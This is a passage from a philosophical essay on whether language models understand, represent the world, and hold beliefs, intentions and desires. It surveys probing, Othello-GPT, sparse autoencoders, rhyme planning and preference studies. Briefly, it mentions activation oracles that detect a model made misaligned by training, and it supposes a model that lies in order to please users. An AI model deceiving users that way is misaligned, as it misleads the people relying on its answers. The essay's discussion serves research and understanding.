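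Something the model learned must have steered it towards promising steps in its proof. A sceptic could suggest that it tried huge numbers of possibilities and kept one that worked, but such a blind search isn't a realistic explanation, because the possible sequences of steps multiply as fast as the conversations in Block's lookup table. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, which makes it hard to describe as a patchwork of old ones.

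If understanding means grasping how things depend on each other, a system that can find such a proof very probably understands a good deal about the mathematics involved. One could test this further by removing an assumption and asking which step fails, or by asking whether the construction would work for a related problem. A finished proof doesn't by itself show whether the system could answer such questions, and it is little evidence of understanding in other subjects. Mathematics is unusually well suited to a system that learns from text, because so much of it consists of relations between statements. A model could be excellent at it and still know too little about transparent bags.

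Some mathematicians object to treating famous problems as tests. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is the understanding that people gain from mathematics. They complain that companies can collect solutions without anyone learning much from them. That complaint would still apply if the AI understood its proofs perfectly, and people could learn a great deal from a proof by a system that understood nothing.

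### What perfect answers would leave open

Better tests can't settle the dispute with Searle, because his argument already assumes perfect performance. If someone gave the man in the Chinese room a conjecture written in Chinese and the rules were good enough, he would return a proof without knowing it was a proof.

For people who think understanding is an ability, success on new and altered problems is about the most direct evidence possible. They should have become much more willing over the past year to credit AI with understanding, at least in mathematics. It is harder to tell from a system's answers whether its states are about anything, because on a teleosemantic theory that depends partly on the system's history.

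Tests of this kind also provide almost no evidence about curiosity, because the tester supplies the question. A model that proves a conjecture on request might never have investigated it without being asked.

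## Looking inside networks for models of the world

Oscar Pfungst could study Clever Hans only from the outside. Researchers can record every number an artificial network computes, change some of those numbers and run the network again. This lets them investigate how the network reaches its answers, which a test score doesn't show.

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a new vector for every token. Engineers often call any of these vectors a representation. Philosophers usually reserve the word for a state that carries information about something, that the system relies on, and that can be wrong.

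### Three tests for a representation

A model continuing "The man with the children" should prefer "is" to "are", because the subject is "man", even though "children" is closer to the verb. If the model gets this right, one explanation is that some vector inside it represents the subject as singular. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets out three tests for such claims, based on information, use and misrepresentation.

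For the information test, researchers label the subjects of many sentences as singular or plural. They run the sentences through the model, record the vector **h** at one layer, and train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the vector. A linear probe computes

**w** · **h** + *b*,

where **w** is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. It answers "plural" if the result is positive and "singular" if it is negative. If the probe is right about new sentences, the vector carries information about number.

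A model can pass this test without having identified the subject of the sentence, because a powerful enough probe could do that itself. A network's layers can keep or lose information about a sentence, but they can't add any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the vectors therefore contain as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, as long as different sentences produce different vectors. The paper concludes that researchers may as well use the best probe available. But anyone who wants to know whether the model identified the subject has a reason to prefer simple probes, and to try the same probe on a network with random weights.

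The use test requires researchers to erase the information about grammatical number from the vector and let the rest of the network run as usual. In Harding's example, the model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% before the erasure, and about 50% each afterwards. If it switched to 99% "was" instead, the erasure would have damaged something else, such as information about tense. Researchers also have to check that the erasure didn't disrupt the model's analysis of the whole sentence, which could also produce wrong verbs.

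The misrepresentation test starts from a mistake, such as the model continuing with "are" when "is" is correct. Suppose the probe reads the model's vector as plural. Researchers push the vector towards values that the probe reads as singular, again leaving everything else unchanged. If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", the wrong verb came from a wrong state. If the probe had read the original vector as singular, the fault would probably lie in the later layers that choose the verb.

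*Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop misrepresentation from the list of criteria. Harding includes it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures, but the paper argues that neither explains anything alone. Dropping it is reasonable if the aim is only to find out which states a network uses, but less so when the question is about intentionality, because a state that could never be wrong would indicate things only as smoke indicates fire. But the corrective intervention assumes a standard of correctness, which Harding supplies by stipulating the task. Millière and Buckner likewise hold that only a theory of what a state is for can distinguish a representation from a mere link in a causal chain.

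### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares. They take turns placing a disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so knowing who placed a disc is not enough to tell its current colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves such as "F5 D6 C3". Each of the 60 possible moves was an arbitrary token, and the input included neither the rules nor any indication of which squares were neighbours. They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and the other on 20 million games in which a program had picked legal moves at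 random.

On new games, the top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random play, 5.17% for the championship network and 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

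They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only a little better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Slightly more complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, retells Li's analogy for the next step. A crow outside a window hears two people calling out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. The players find seeds on its perch, laid out like the current board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, which makes it hard to deny that the crow was using the seeds.

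To change the network's representation of the board, Li and colleagues chose a square, such as E6, which held a white disc, and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed from white to black. They repeated this at each later layer, since those layers also drew on activity from before the change. The network's predictions then fitted the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

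A sceptic could still object that only the more complex probes recovered the board. A powerful enough classifier could probably pick out the jet stream from the numbers in a climate model, and nobody thinks the model understands jet streams.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) greatly weakened this objection by showing that the earlier probes had looked for the wrong thing. The network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for linear probes for black and white. This scheme suits the task because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when the board is described from the mover's side. The result also shows that a failed probe is weak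 evidence that information is absent, since the network may represent it in a form nobody has looked for.

Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc with simple addition:

**x**′ = **x** + α**d**,

where **x** is the network's activity, **d** is the direction their probe had found for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the push. In 1,000 test positions, they compared the network's top choices with the moves that were legal on the altered board. Without any intervention the network made an average of 2.72 errors per position, and with it 0.10, about the same as with Li's more elaborate method. Removing a disc from the internal board worked even better, with 0.02 errors.

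These experiments settle the information and use tests. They also partly address the misrepresentation test, since a false internal board led to moves that were illegal on the real one. A complete test would start with illegal moves the network makes on its own, check whether the probe's reading of any square differs from the real board, and correct that square in the internal board. The championship network would suit this test better because the other network makes hardly any mistakes.

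A network's training data also affects what it relies on. Li and colleagues measured how much each square of the internal board affected the network's preferred move. In the network trained on random games, only squares that made the move legal mattered much. The network trained on championship games was also sensitive to distant squares with no bearing on legality, as a strong player would be, although nobody had trained it to win.

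The result doesn't depend on one small network either. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game. They recovered the board from the models' activity with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar features.

### Many small rules

Researchers often call an internal structure a world model if it mirrors relations in some domain and the system's success depends on it. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board meets this definition, but the network doesn't compute it as a human programmer would, by applying one general rule for flipping discs after each move. The network has only eight layers, too few to replay a game that can last 60 moves in that way.

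Lin and colleagues (2024) instead found a large collection of local rules, which researchers call a bag of heuristics. Beckmann and Queloz describe one rule that updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other rules detect patterns of discs that make a given move legal. "Clock neurons" track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common late on, such as those at the edge of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein say in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that there are thousands of these rules and that some conflict with others.

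Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that, in the second half of games, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which its representation of the whole board became correct. When few squares are empty, simpler cues may be enough to find the legal moves. But editing the board representation late in the game still changed the network's moves as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network was still using that representation too.

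The heuristics are evidence against the idea that the network discovered the rules of Othello in anything like the form in a rulebook. But the network still uses a model of the board, even if it relies on many local rules to work out the board and choose moves from it. Changing one square in that model changes the network's choices to fit the altered board, including when that board never occurs in play.

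The case that Othello-GPT has a world model is weaker under stricter definitions. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reserve the term for something a system can use to try out possible futures before it acts. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves on its internal board. Its training did little to encourage this, since it rewarded predicting the next move rather than winning.

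### Places, bridges and state capitals

In Othello, researchers knew exactly what the hidden world was. Language models learn from text about many subjects, so it is harder to know what to look for.

Places and dates are a good start because their coordinates are known. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) gave the names of places and events to Llama-2, an open model that had learned only from text, and trained linear probes on its activity. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes recovered locations and dates well enough to produce a recognisable world map and timeline. Some single neurons also tracked position in space or time. These results pass the information test. For a use test, researchers could shift the model's activity for Lyon to a position in Japan and check whether its travel advice changed to match.

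Probes detect only what researchers train them to detect. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that can find patterns researchers didn't choose in advance. It learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When Templeton and colleagues set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature clearly affects what the model writes, but critics have shown that some features from these autoencoders are statistical artefacts or fail to generalise beyond the data used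 to find them.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced chains of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found activity for "Texas" before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this with activity for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had combined two separately stored facts instead of recalling a memorised answer, and the researchers could change one fact and leave the other in place. This is the same kind of test as switching a subject from singular to plural, but for facts about the world instead of grammar. The researchers also found that many of the same features were active for a concept in English, French and Chinese.

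Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found features that reflect how confident a model is in its knowledge of a particular person or thing. These features may be relevant to curiosity, which on Loewenstein's account requires something that registers a gap in what one knows. They could do that, but they wouldn't provide any motive to fill the gap.

In another approach, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained language models, which they call activation oracles, to take a network's activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the oracles work well on kinds of cases they weren't trained on. For example, they can reveal that further training has made a model misaligned, meaning it acts against its developers' aims.

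Translation has the same drawback as a powerful probe when the goal is to learn what a network represents. The translator is a language model with a great deal of knowledge, and a sensible description might reflect that knowledge as much as the network's activity. Researchers can check by editing the activity and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes as the description implies.

### Grading understanding by mechanism

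If understanding means grasping connections, one could judge a system's understanding by the connections inside it. Beckmann and Queloz propose three grades of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and, at its best, keeps them up to date, as Othello-GPT does when it tracks the board. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a compact procedure that generates them.

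Their main example of principled understanding is a small transformer that Nanda and other colleagues trained to do addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 13 (126 − 113). The network soon got every training example right but still failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

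When the researchers took the trained network apart, they found that it turned each number into an angle and added the angles. With ω = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, it used the identity

cos ω(*a* + *b*) = cos ω*a* cos ω*b* − sin ω*a* sin ω*b*

and its counterpart for the sine. It then scored every possible answer *c* by cos ω(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is greatest when *c* is correct. A single cosine is nearly flat at its peak, so 12 and 14 would score almost as well as 13. The network therefore added the scores for five values of *k*, and only the right answer did well on all of them.

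The network learned its trigonometric method during training; nobody had programmed it in. But the designers had added a penalty for large weights, which favours simpler solutions, and without this penalty the network didn't move from memorised sums to a general method.

Large models are rarely this tidy. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimates the total at around 92 and separately computes that it ends in 5. It combines these and other partial results to get 95. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway favours sports in general, and another links the name to basketball. Critics can reasonably doubt that such a collection of partial methods amounts to understanding, even if each one is useful.

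The patches can also interfere with each other. Some models contain a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms regardless of their content. But other mechanisms respond to the content and overpower this circuit, so a model is less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions".

Beckmann and Queloz accept much of this. They agree that a model doesn't understand when it relies only on memorised answers or shallow shortcuts. They compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise. People use shortcuts too, but they think people can also override them and look for a few principles that explain a lot. They conclude that models can have real but scattered understanding, which doesn't justify trusting them as we trust a mind that looks for such principles.

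This is a good answer to the claim that a model with a patchwork of mechanisms cannot understand anything. A student who knows a general method but sometimes falls back on a bad habit still understands the method. There is also evidence that the better mechanisms can be partly separated from the rest. Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed weights that matter only for a few inputs, and the model became worse at reciting text and recalling facts but kept most of its ability to reason logically. The answer is weaker when the model has no general method. A model may have thousands of local rules that cover every Othello position that matters and still not grasp why moves are legal. How much that counts against understanding depends on whether understanding requires a unified principle or only the right answers when conditions change.

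### What structure leaves open

Inspection is most useful where test scores are ambiguous. The circuit inside one model shows that it can follow an argument's form, and that it makes mistakes on absurd syllogisms because something else interferes. Good scores can also mislead, as they did with the network that predicted orbits without using a law of gravity. Liu and colleagues later found the force in a similar network, where it passes the information test but has not yet passed the use test.

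None of this would have changed Searle's mind. He argued that a program's internal structure, however elaborate, was not enough for meaning. If someone showed the man in his room that some of Othello-GPT's numbers formed a grid, the man still would not know that the grid represented a game board.

Even someone who disagrees with Searle can question what the network's internal board is about. Nobody played the 20 million random games on a physical board, so it can't be about any particular board. It might be about positions in an abstract game, or only about which moves can follow which. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that a structural match alone doesn't settle such questions.

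Settling them requires a theory of content. On a teleosemantic theory, for example, the state is about the position if training preserved the state because it tracked the position. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories. If any of these theories is right, probes and interventions can show which of a model's states have content and help to establish what they are about. Someone who thinks that content requires consciousness can accept the results of all these experiments and still deny that the network represents anything.

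## Evidence for beliefs, desires and intentions

Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the board that guides its moves, but few people would say that it believes anything about Othello or wants to win. Beliefs and desires explain behaviour together. Someone who packs an umbrella usually thinks it may rain and wants to stay dry, and neither state alone would explain the packing. Showing that a language model has beliefs and desires requires evidence that it has representations and evidence about how it acts on them.

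### Taking the intentional stance

Someone playing chess against a computer predicts its next move by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move, though they could in principle work from the physics of its circuits or from its program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if the strategy reliably predicts its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them, even for people.

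Dennett's view is the best-known form of interpretationism. Goldstein and Levinstein quote a version by Robert Stalnaker that defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. An encyclopedia has no beliefs under this definition, however much information it contains, because it doesn't act.

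Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue more directly that chatbots have minds. They start from what anyone can observe, such as ChatGPT understanding and answering a question about the capital of France. They argue that only a system with beliefs and desires can answer questions and make suggestions, so ChatGPT must have both. They don't think this conclusion needs support from theories of mental representation or from research on how neural networks work internally.

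Cappelen and Dever's book also describes two mistakes they think sceptics make. The first, essentially the redescription fallacy, is to conclude that a model does nothing more than predict text because it was trained to predict text. The second is to treat a model's strange errors as proof that it has no mind. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans can't have minds because we don't remember what happened 742 days ago.

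The obvious objection is that everyday descriptions apply too easily to be good evidence. A pocket calculator answers questions about multiplication, and Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist asked people about their fathers. Cappelen and Dever could reply that we stop describing the calculator this way when someone challenges us, but keep saying that ChatGPT understood the question. But people stop because they know how a calculator works, or because it can't handle a follow-up question. So observing that a system answers questions isn't enough, and the evidence comes from how the system works or the range of things it can do.

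Dennett accepted that even a thermostat has beliefs of a very thin kind, and thought that richer behaviour supports attributing richer beliefs. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, objects that the intentional stance is only a tool for predicting behaviour, and that a useful prediction doesn't make a belief meaningful to the system itself. An interpretationist would answer that there is no further fact about meaning. More behavioural evidence can't resolve this disagreement, but it can show whether language models meet the interpretationist's standard.

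### Are models stable enough to have attitudes?

Goldstein and Levinstein test for beliefs and desires by looking for representations of the world and for stable dispositions to act on them. They consider the evidence for representations strong, but they leave open whether models have the dispositions in the 2026 version of their paper.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a chatbot could have beliefs and desires even though it only writes text, because a person who could act only by writing would still have them. They also discuss experiments by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. After playing the responder, GPT-4 made the same offers as the proposer, but an earlier version of ChatGPT made more generous ones. Goldstein and Levinstein take this kind of adjustment as a sign of strategic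 planning. It could also be a sign of instability, if playing one role simply changed the text the model then produced in the other.

Coding agents are better evidence. They divide a task into smaller goals, edit several files, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes the code has a bug and wants the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein object that the user sets the agent's goal, and that each session starts without memories of the last unless the software around the model keeps records. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that post-training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than a capacity to weigh one norm against another.

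They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. If a small change in wording produces very different behaviour, it is hard to interpret that behaviour as different ways of pursuing one goal. One possible answer is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another agent is writing. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the outputs, and that some of them are lies. But almost any output could be an attempt to please somebody, so this second answer needs independent evidence of what the model believes. The same evidence would be needed to show that the model was lying.

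In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) suggested another source of the instability. Working out what a document's author believed and wanted helps to predict its text. Andreas argued that models infer these beliefs and goals from the text so far, and that the inferences guide what they write next, much as a person's intentions guide what they say. When a prompt changes the apparent author, the beliefs and goals change too. They might then belong to a character the model is portraying, which would leave open whether the model has any of its own.

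### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

1. **Accuracy.** The state generally marks true statements as true and false ones as false, at least on subjects the model knows about.
2. **Coherence.** It respects logic, so that a model that marks a statement as true marks its negation as false.
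3. **Uniformity.** It works in the same way across subjects, from geography to medicine.
4. **Use.** The model relies on it when deciding what to write.

People meet these conditions imperfectly, so the conditions are a matter of degree, but they still exclude a lot. For example, a state that was accurate about cities but meaningless for chemistry would look more like knowledge of one kind of sentence than like belief.

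The early evidence for beliefs failed on coherence. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence was true, and the probes did well on new subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that probes of this kind didn't generalize to negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so the probes had not simply learned to detect truth.

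Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by building negation into the search. They looked for a pattern of activity that gave each statement *x* a probability *p*(*x*) such that

*p*(*x*) + *p*(not *x*) = 1,

while discouraging the answer of one half for everything. Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that many properties other than truth behave this way. Most people accept exactly one of a statement and its negation, for example, so a probe could satisfy the equation by tracking popular opinion.

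Later work explains much of the failure on negated sentences. Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that models separate true from false statements along two directions. One, **g**, tracks truth in every sentence, and the other, **q**, reverses when the sentence contains "not". Let *t* be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. Leaving aside what all the sentences have in common, the model's activity is then roughly

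*t*(**g** + **q**) for ordinary sentences, and *t*(**g** − **q**) for negated ones.

A probe trained only on ordinary sentences learns the direction **g** + **q**. Its reading of a negated sentence is

*t*(**g** − **q**) · (**g** + **q**) = *t*(|**g**|² − |**q**|²).

If **g** and **q** are about equally long, the probe's score for a negated sentence is close to zero whether the sentence is true or false. If **q** is longer, the probe mislabels every negated sentence. Bürger and colleagues trained a probe on both affirmative and negated sentences so that it could pick out **g**. It distinguished true from false statements with 94% accuracy, so the models had a more coherent representation of truth than the earlier probes could detect.

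There is also some evidence of use. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams describes experiments in which researchers pushed a model's activity towards the region for false statements, and the model began to respond as if Paris were not the capital of France. Uniformity is less certain, because most of these studies use short factual sentences with undisputed answers. The studies also don't entirely rule out that the state tracks what a reliable author would write, which for these sentences is nearly always the truth.

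Some experiments suggest that prediction alone can produce something like degrees of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on strings produced by processes with hidden states. Suppose a hidden machine switches between several settings and prints a symbol at each step. An ideal observer would give each setting *s* a probability *b*(*s*), and after seeing a symbol *o* would update it to

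*b*′(*s*′) ∝ Σₛ *b*(*s*) P(*s*′, *o* | *s*),

where P(*s*′, *o* | *s*) is the chance that the machine prints *o* and moves from *s* to *s*′. Shai and colleagues found these probabilities laid out in the network's activity, even when the pattern they formed was a fractal. No one had rewarded the network for estimating the hidden setting. The result shows that a network can keep track of its uncertainty about something it never observes, but the networks had nothing to do with their estimates except predict more symbols.

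The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong evidence against it. A model can take in corrections and examples during a conversation, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be enough for temporary beliefs. But its weights normally stay fixed after training, so by Helton's standard the facts stored in them might not be beliefs, even though the model uses them.

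### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should drop that belief if the fridge is empty, whereas someone who intends to put beer there should buy some. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives a well-known definition of intention as "choice with commitment". A system that writes one token at a time might seem unable to have intentions, since it only ever needs to choose the next token.

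Rhyming verse is a good way to test whether a model plans ahead. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a poem beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and other possible rhymes were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the planned ending had influenced the words before it as well as the rhyme. When they inserted "green", the line ended with that word, although it didn't rhyme.

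This evidence came from a few examples in one model that outsiders couldn't inspect. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models. They distinguish forward planning, in which the model represents a later word in advance, from backward planning, in which that representation shapes the words before the planned one. To change a planned rhyme, they pushed the model's activity in a particular direction, as Nanda and colleagues had done with Othello-GPT. They calculated the direction by taking the model's average activity at the end of lines with the new rhyme and subtracting its average at the end of lines with the old one.

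After a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test for backward planning, they deleted the last word of such lines and asked the models to supply it without seeing the first line of the couplet. All the models produced the right rhyme more often than chance, which means the earlier words in the line led towards it.

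Other results give less support to the idea that models plan their rhymes. A model could rhyme without planning, by looking back at the last word of the previous line when it needs a rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this by copying activity from a run with one rhyme into a run with another. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activity at the line break changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, even though probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break. These two models kept relying on activity at the word they had to rhyme with. Some of the successful steering in Maar and colleagues' study was also applied at that word, so it may have changed the sound the model had to match more than any ending it had chosen.

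*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) likewise found forward planning in the larger Qwen-3 models but little sign of strong backward planning. Its interventions produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but even the best model normally rhymed correctly only 60% of the time. The evidence for planning is therefore good for Claude 3.5 Haiku, reasonable for Gemma-3-27B and mixed for the other open models. The models in these studies are much weaker than the best current ones, and planning seems to increase with size.

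### Is the planned rhyme an intention?

Williams compares such findings with five features that philosophers associate with intentions. An intention directs behaviour instead of describing the world. It can concern the distant future, like a plan to retire, and leave details open, like a plan to find a well-paid job. It commits a person to one course of action. It also fits into wider planning, so someone who intends to go on holiday looks for tickets and doesn't arrange to work that week.

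The "rabbit" features fit planning well, because they influence the words leading up to the rhyme. Williams also considers function vectors, which are internal states that make a model carry out a kind of task. When researchers took one from a model that was producing opposites and inserted it while the model processed the word "common", the model answered "rare". Such a state is fairly abstract, since it specifies a task but not a word.

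It is harder to say whether either kind of state is an intention or only a prediction. In pretraining, the model predicts words that someone else wrote, and nothing it does can change them. A "rabbit" feature that arose only from pretraining might have the function of predicting how the poet will finish the line. Williams thinks a model is more likely to have states with the function of directing its behaviour if its training also used text it generated itself, as happens when models learn from rewards for their own answers. Once a model is writing, the difference between predicting and deciding becomes less clear, because its prediction helps bring about the predicted text.

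Williams thinks the resemblance is weakest on commitment. At the end of the line about the carrot, the features for "habit" and "grab it" were active along with "rabbit", and all of them influenced what followed. If the model writes the couplet ten times, it might end with "rabbit" seven times and with something else the other three. That looks more like having competing desires than having made a decision. Williams concludes that models have states that resemble intentions in many ways but differ from human ones in important respects, and he doubts there is a clear-cut answer to whether they are really intentions.

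He accepts that researchers may yet find something in the network that settles on one option. They may also find it outside the network. A coding agent often writes a list of steps and then follows it for hours. The list rules out alternatives and leads the agent to look for ways to carry out each step, which is much of what an intention does for a person. Being written down doesn't disqualify the plan, since people also rely on calendars and notes. But the agent may abandon the list for no good reason. How often it does this is a better test of commitment than any evidence about rhymes.

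These findings weaken the case of Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who argued that chatbots' sentences are meaningless because chatbots can't plausibly have intentions. Intending a reader to believe something still requires much more than planning a word. However, Williams and others argue, in a paper on artists summarised on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may arise in some generative models.

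*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers can't reliably identify beliefs, desires or intentions just by finding internal states with the right functions. A state that acts like an intention in a prepared couplet may do something different in ordinary use, so researchers also have to study behaviour.

### Sampling and responsibility

Keshet gives commitment a larger role. He holds that people are responsible for their actions because they can recognise them as their own and answer for them. Someone who lies has committed themselves to a course of action, while someone who knocks over a vase during a seizure has not. Keshet argues that a language model commits itself to nothing. The software picks each token from the model's probabilities, often partly at random, so running it again may produce a different answer by chance rather than by choice.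 A model may even say that people should keep their promises and later defend breaking them, without being committed to either position.

Keshet is right that randomness doesn't amount to choice, but it doesn't exclude choice either. The software can also be set to take the most probable token every time. The model would then always give the same answer to the same prompt, and nobody would think this made it responsible. So the argument depends less on sampling than on Keshet's claim that nothing the model represents has meaning for the model itself. He supports this with Searle's argument, the symbol grounding problem, and the claim that models learn only to predict text and don't generate any during training. That last claim is true of pretraining but not of much of post-training.

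Responsibility also requires more than intention. A dog may intend to take sausages off a table, but most people wouldn't hold it morally responsible for theft. So Keshet could be right that companies and users should answer for what models do, even if some models have intentions.

### Pursuing a goal and wanting something

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it out of habit, or because it wants the food and expects pressing to produce it. To find out which, psychologists can make the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and then give the rat the lever again without any food. The rat will keep pressing if it acts from habit, but press less if it was pressing to get the food.

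Patrick Butlin draws a similar distinction for machines in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024). He argues that a system that learns from rewards can meet the conditions for a minimal kind of agency, because feedback has shaped its behaviour to obtain those rewards. A system that also uses a model of its environment to compare the results of possible actions can do something closer to acting for reasons. So a machine may pursue a goal without having anything like a desire. A desire would have to represent the outcome and combine with the machine's beliefs about how to reach it. Some philosophers add that desire requires a capacity for pleasure, in which case successful planning would not be enough for a machine to have desires.

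Pursuing a goal is the easier of the two to test, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that researchers have no established method for determining an agent's goals.

In that paper's case study, a language model agent had to reach a target on a grid with obstacles. It did worse on harder grids, but about equally well when the researchers changed a grid without changing its difficulty. This suggests that the agent was tracking the target and not the appearance of particular grids. The result doesn't show that reaching the target mattered to the agent beyond the instruction to go there.

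If models have desires, their choices should also fit together. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs drawn from about 500 described outcomes. They then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, so that

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ turns the difference in value into a probability. This worked better for larger models. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

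This consistency is striking, but it is limited evidence of desire. The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent even though it was responding to the order of the options. A model could also learn a consistent ranking from human writing, which contains a great deal of information about what people value. Answers to a questionnaire also don't show what an agent would do if getting one of the outcomes took effort. Better evidence would come from a model that made the same trade-offs in its answers and in long tasks, under many different wordings.

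### Whose goals are they?

Even if a model pursues some goals consistently, one might say that the goals belong to its developers, because they chose what to reward. Some researchers, such as Richard Sutton, go further and deny that language models have goals at all.

But people didn't choose their first goals either, and a child's taste for novelty is still the child's own even though evolution supplied it. Goldstein and Levinstein note that training adjusts weights in the direction of improvement, while the mutations in natural selection are random. They don't think this difference affects whether the resulting states have functions of their own, and it is hard to see why it would affect whether a goal belongs to the system.

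Upbringing is a closer comparison than evolution, because developers, like parents, have purposes and evolution doesn't. Parents may deliberately teach a child to be honest, partly for their own convenience. The honesty becomes the child's own as it starts to guide what they do when nobody is watching, and as they become able to question it and weigh it against other things they care about. Few people would say that an adult's honesty isn't their own just because someone taught it to them.

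By this standard, a goal that comes from training could belong to the model, but only if it were stable enough. A tendency to be helpful that disappears when the user rewords a request is too unstable, like the manners of a child who is polite only in front of a strict teacher. A goal that comes from a prompt is more like a task a manager gives an employee, who usually takes it on because of something they already want, such as pay or the respect of their colleagues. An agent that fixes a bug on request would have a similar reason of its own only if training had given it some lasting concern that fixing the bug served.

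## Experiments with agents that are rewarded for curiosity

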